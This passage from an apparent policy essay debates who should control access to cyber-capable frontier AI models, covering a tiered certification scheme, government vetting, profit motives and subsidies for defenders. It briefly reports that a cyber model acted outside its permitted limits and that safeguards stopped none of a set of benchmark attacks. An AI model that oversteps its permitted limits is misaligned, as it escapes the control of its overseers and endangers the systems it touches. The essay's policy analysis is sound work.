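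Supporters of open release think both are too restrictive. After the attack on Hugging Face, its co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that defenders everywhere, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that tiers prevent defenders from scanning their code but fail to keep capable models from attackers. A security researcher who blogs as joshuasaxe181906 warns in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that restrictions also make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to invent new defences. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it.

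Their argument is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model, because restriction then holds back only people who obey the rules. It was weaker in April, when no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. The argument also assumes that more people searching for faults will lead to more repairs. That is likely when companies search their own code, but curl's maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and more outside searchers would have sent them more.

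Incident response is a better reason to widen access. A company investigating an attack needs help understanding malicious code, and its work doesn't burden volunteers. After the Hugging Face case, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that developers should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation" rather than simply remove their safeguards. Anthropic's October tiers are an attempt to do this.

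### Who should decide

Toh and Jain propose taking decisions about access away from developers. They compare three ways of assigning models to tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is quick but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify each model against published criteria.

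Such a body would assign a model to tier 1, 2 or 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the possible consequences in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The model's overall tier is the highest of the four:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A homework tutor built on a frontier model might count as tier 1 for its purpose but tier 3 for its capability, so it would go in tier 3. Toh and Jain also define X as the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. It may not exceed a limit, B, which depends on the same four measures:

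X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

B must not rise as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and must not fall as demonstrated safety improves. Toh and Jain give no formula for B, so a regulator would still have to set the limits.

Toh and Jain's rules might also be too strict for a model sold in two forms. Fable has nearly the same capability as Mythos, so it would probably belong in tier 3, which is for vetted organisations. Applied literally, the rules would take Fable away from the public even if its safeguards worked. Toh and Jain accept that limiting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that their scheme would need regulators to coordinate across borders.

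The US government came closest to public control in June, when it approved individual customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, but there is a reasonable case for it. A government may know from its intelligence agencies which organisations are fronts for attackers, and it doesn't earn more by approving more customers. It can also hold competing companies to the same rule, so that a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. Officials feared that criminals could attack critical networks with such models, and the public would bear much of the damage. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads a technology council for President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", according to O'Brien. If that description is fair, it is hard to argue that the company alone should decide who can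 buy the model.

In practice, the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently. On 22 June, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and announced wider partnerships in countries including Japan, Germany and Poland, while the government still barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals its newest models. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the two companies' models scored similarly on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, 85.6% for OpenAI's and 83.8% for Mythos 5, and that it was unclear why only OpenAI could go ahead. The White House did not respond to questions.

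Government control can leave out the same people as company control. An official in Washington has little reason to put a Nigerian bank ahead of an American one. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) mentions an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency as an alternative, but describes an arms race as more likely in the current political climate. A national system would be easier to set up, and it could avoid the worst problems of June if it published its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and granted a right of appeal.

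### Safety or profit?

Critics of restricted access suspect that it also serves publicity and profit. Warnings about a dangerous model attract attention, and scarcity makes customers want it more. A developer can also use restrictions to hide a lack of capacity. Schneier called Glasswing a PR move and told Waters that Anthropic could not have met demand for a wide release of Mythos. Axios wrote that selective access gave both developers "the best of both worlds", because they could make money from hacking tools while keeping those tools from criminals.

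Waters concludes that outsiders can't tell self-interest from caution. He acknowledges that Anthropic's offer of $100 million in free use counts against simple profiteering, but a company might also spend that much to win customers. The restriction could still be useful if the motive were commercial, but motive matters because a company driven mainly by profit would keep a restriction that no longer protected anyone, or drop one too early.

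A company concerned with safety should state its conditions for wider access in advance, publish results that make it look bad, and widen access once it has met those conditions. These actions would help distinguish concern for safety from other motives.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a clear public standard for its safeguards. Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards but not how well they had to work, so outsiders couldn't check whether they met its standard when it released Fable 5 in June. OpenAI has published risk levels and the factors it considers when approving users, but its staff decide what counts as enough protection.

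Anthropic and OpenAI are more open about unfavourable results. Anthropic publishes the patch counts that Garrity used to call Glasswing a failure, and it disclosed that Red Team safeguards stopped none of its benchmark attacks. OpenAI reported how often GPT-5.6-Cyber had acted outside its permitted limits, though alongside a much better figure for the successor it was launching. Both companies still withhold the refusal rates that would show the harm exclusion does.

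OpenAI and Anthropic have also widened access, but this is weaker evidence of a safety motive than it seems, because more users usually mean more sales. If computing capacity was the real limit, Anthropic would have expanded access when it got more chips rather than when it had better safeguards, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to compare the dates. Decisions that cost a company money are more convincing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release and stopped taking individual applications for Daybreak Red. Restriction is therefore unlikely to be only a sales technique, though these examples don't show that every restriction is made for safety.

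### Subsidies and other remedies

Both developers have offered help to defenders who can't afford their models. The table shows the main offers of 2026.

| Announced | Developer | Recipients | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Glasswing members and open-source security groups | Up to $100 million in free use, $4 million in donations |
| June | Anthropic | US states | $15 million |
| August | Anthropic | Organisations that help to secure open-source software | $35 million in credits |
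| September | OpenAI | Essential services, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support |

California and Texas were among the first to join the offer to states, according to Hoodline (2026). OpenAI is providing its billion dollars of subsidised access first in the United States, and aims for recipients to use it within six months, by about March 2027. OpenAI had also offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits after attacks on US water systems. Its free scanning service had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

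Most of this is access to the donor's own products, which probably costs the developer less to provide than the stated value. Recipients may also become paying customers once the subsidy ends. Glasswing exposed a shortage of people to check findings and write patches. Credits are poorly suited to fixing that shortage because a volunteer who takes a month off work to repair a program can't live on them. Anthropic's $35 million fund does support patching and ways to automate it. OpenAI offers training and hands-on help, including a pilot with an organisation that shares threat information among US public bodies. Neither company has reported how many flaws its subsidies helped to fix.

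Opening a tier to individuals has smaller drawbacks and helps maintainers and researchers who don't belong to a company. Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access, and from 15 December 2026 they need a phishing-resistant sign-in method. This should prevent some account theft with little inconvenience to users.

Security products can reach people who would never apply for access. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists vendors such as CrowdStrike and Darktrace that have added the company's models to their tools, so their customers benefit without being vetted. But this gives approved vendors another advantage over their rivals.

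Public money could pay for the same work without making anyone depend on a particular AI developer. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends that governments fund the search for vulnerabilities in open-source software and keep up federal programmes that help organisations fix them. It also recommends extending Glasswing, because the developers of open-source software and of the systems that run power stations and factories may lack both money and access.
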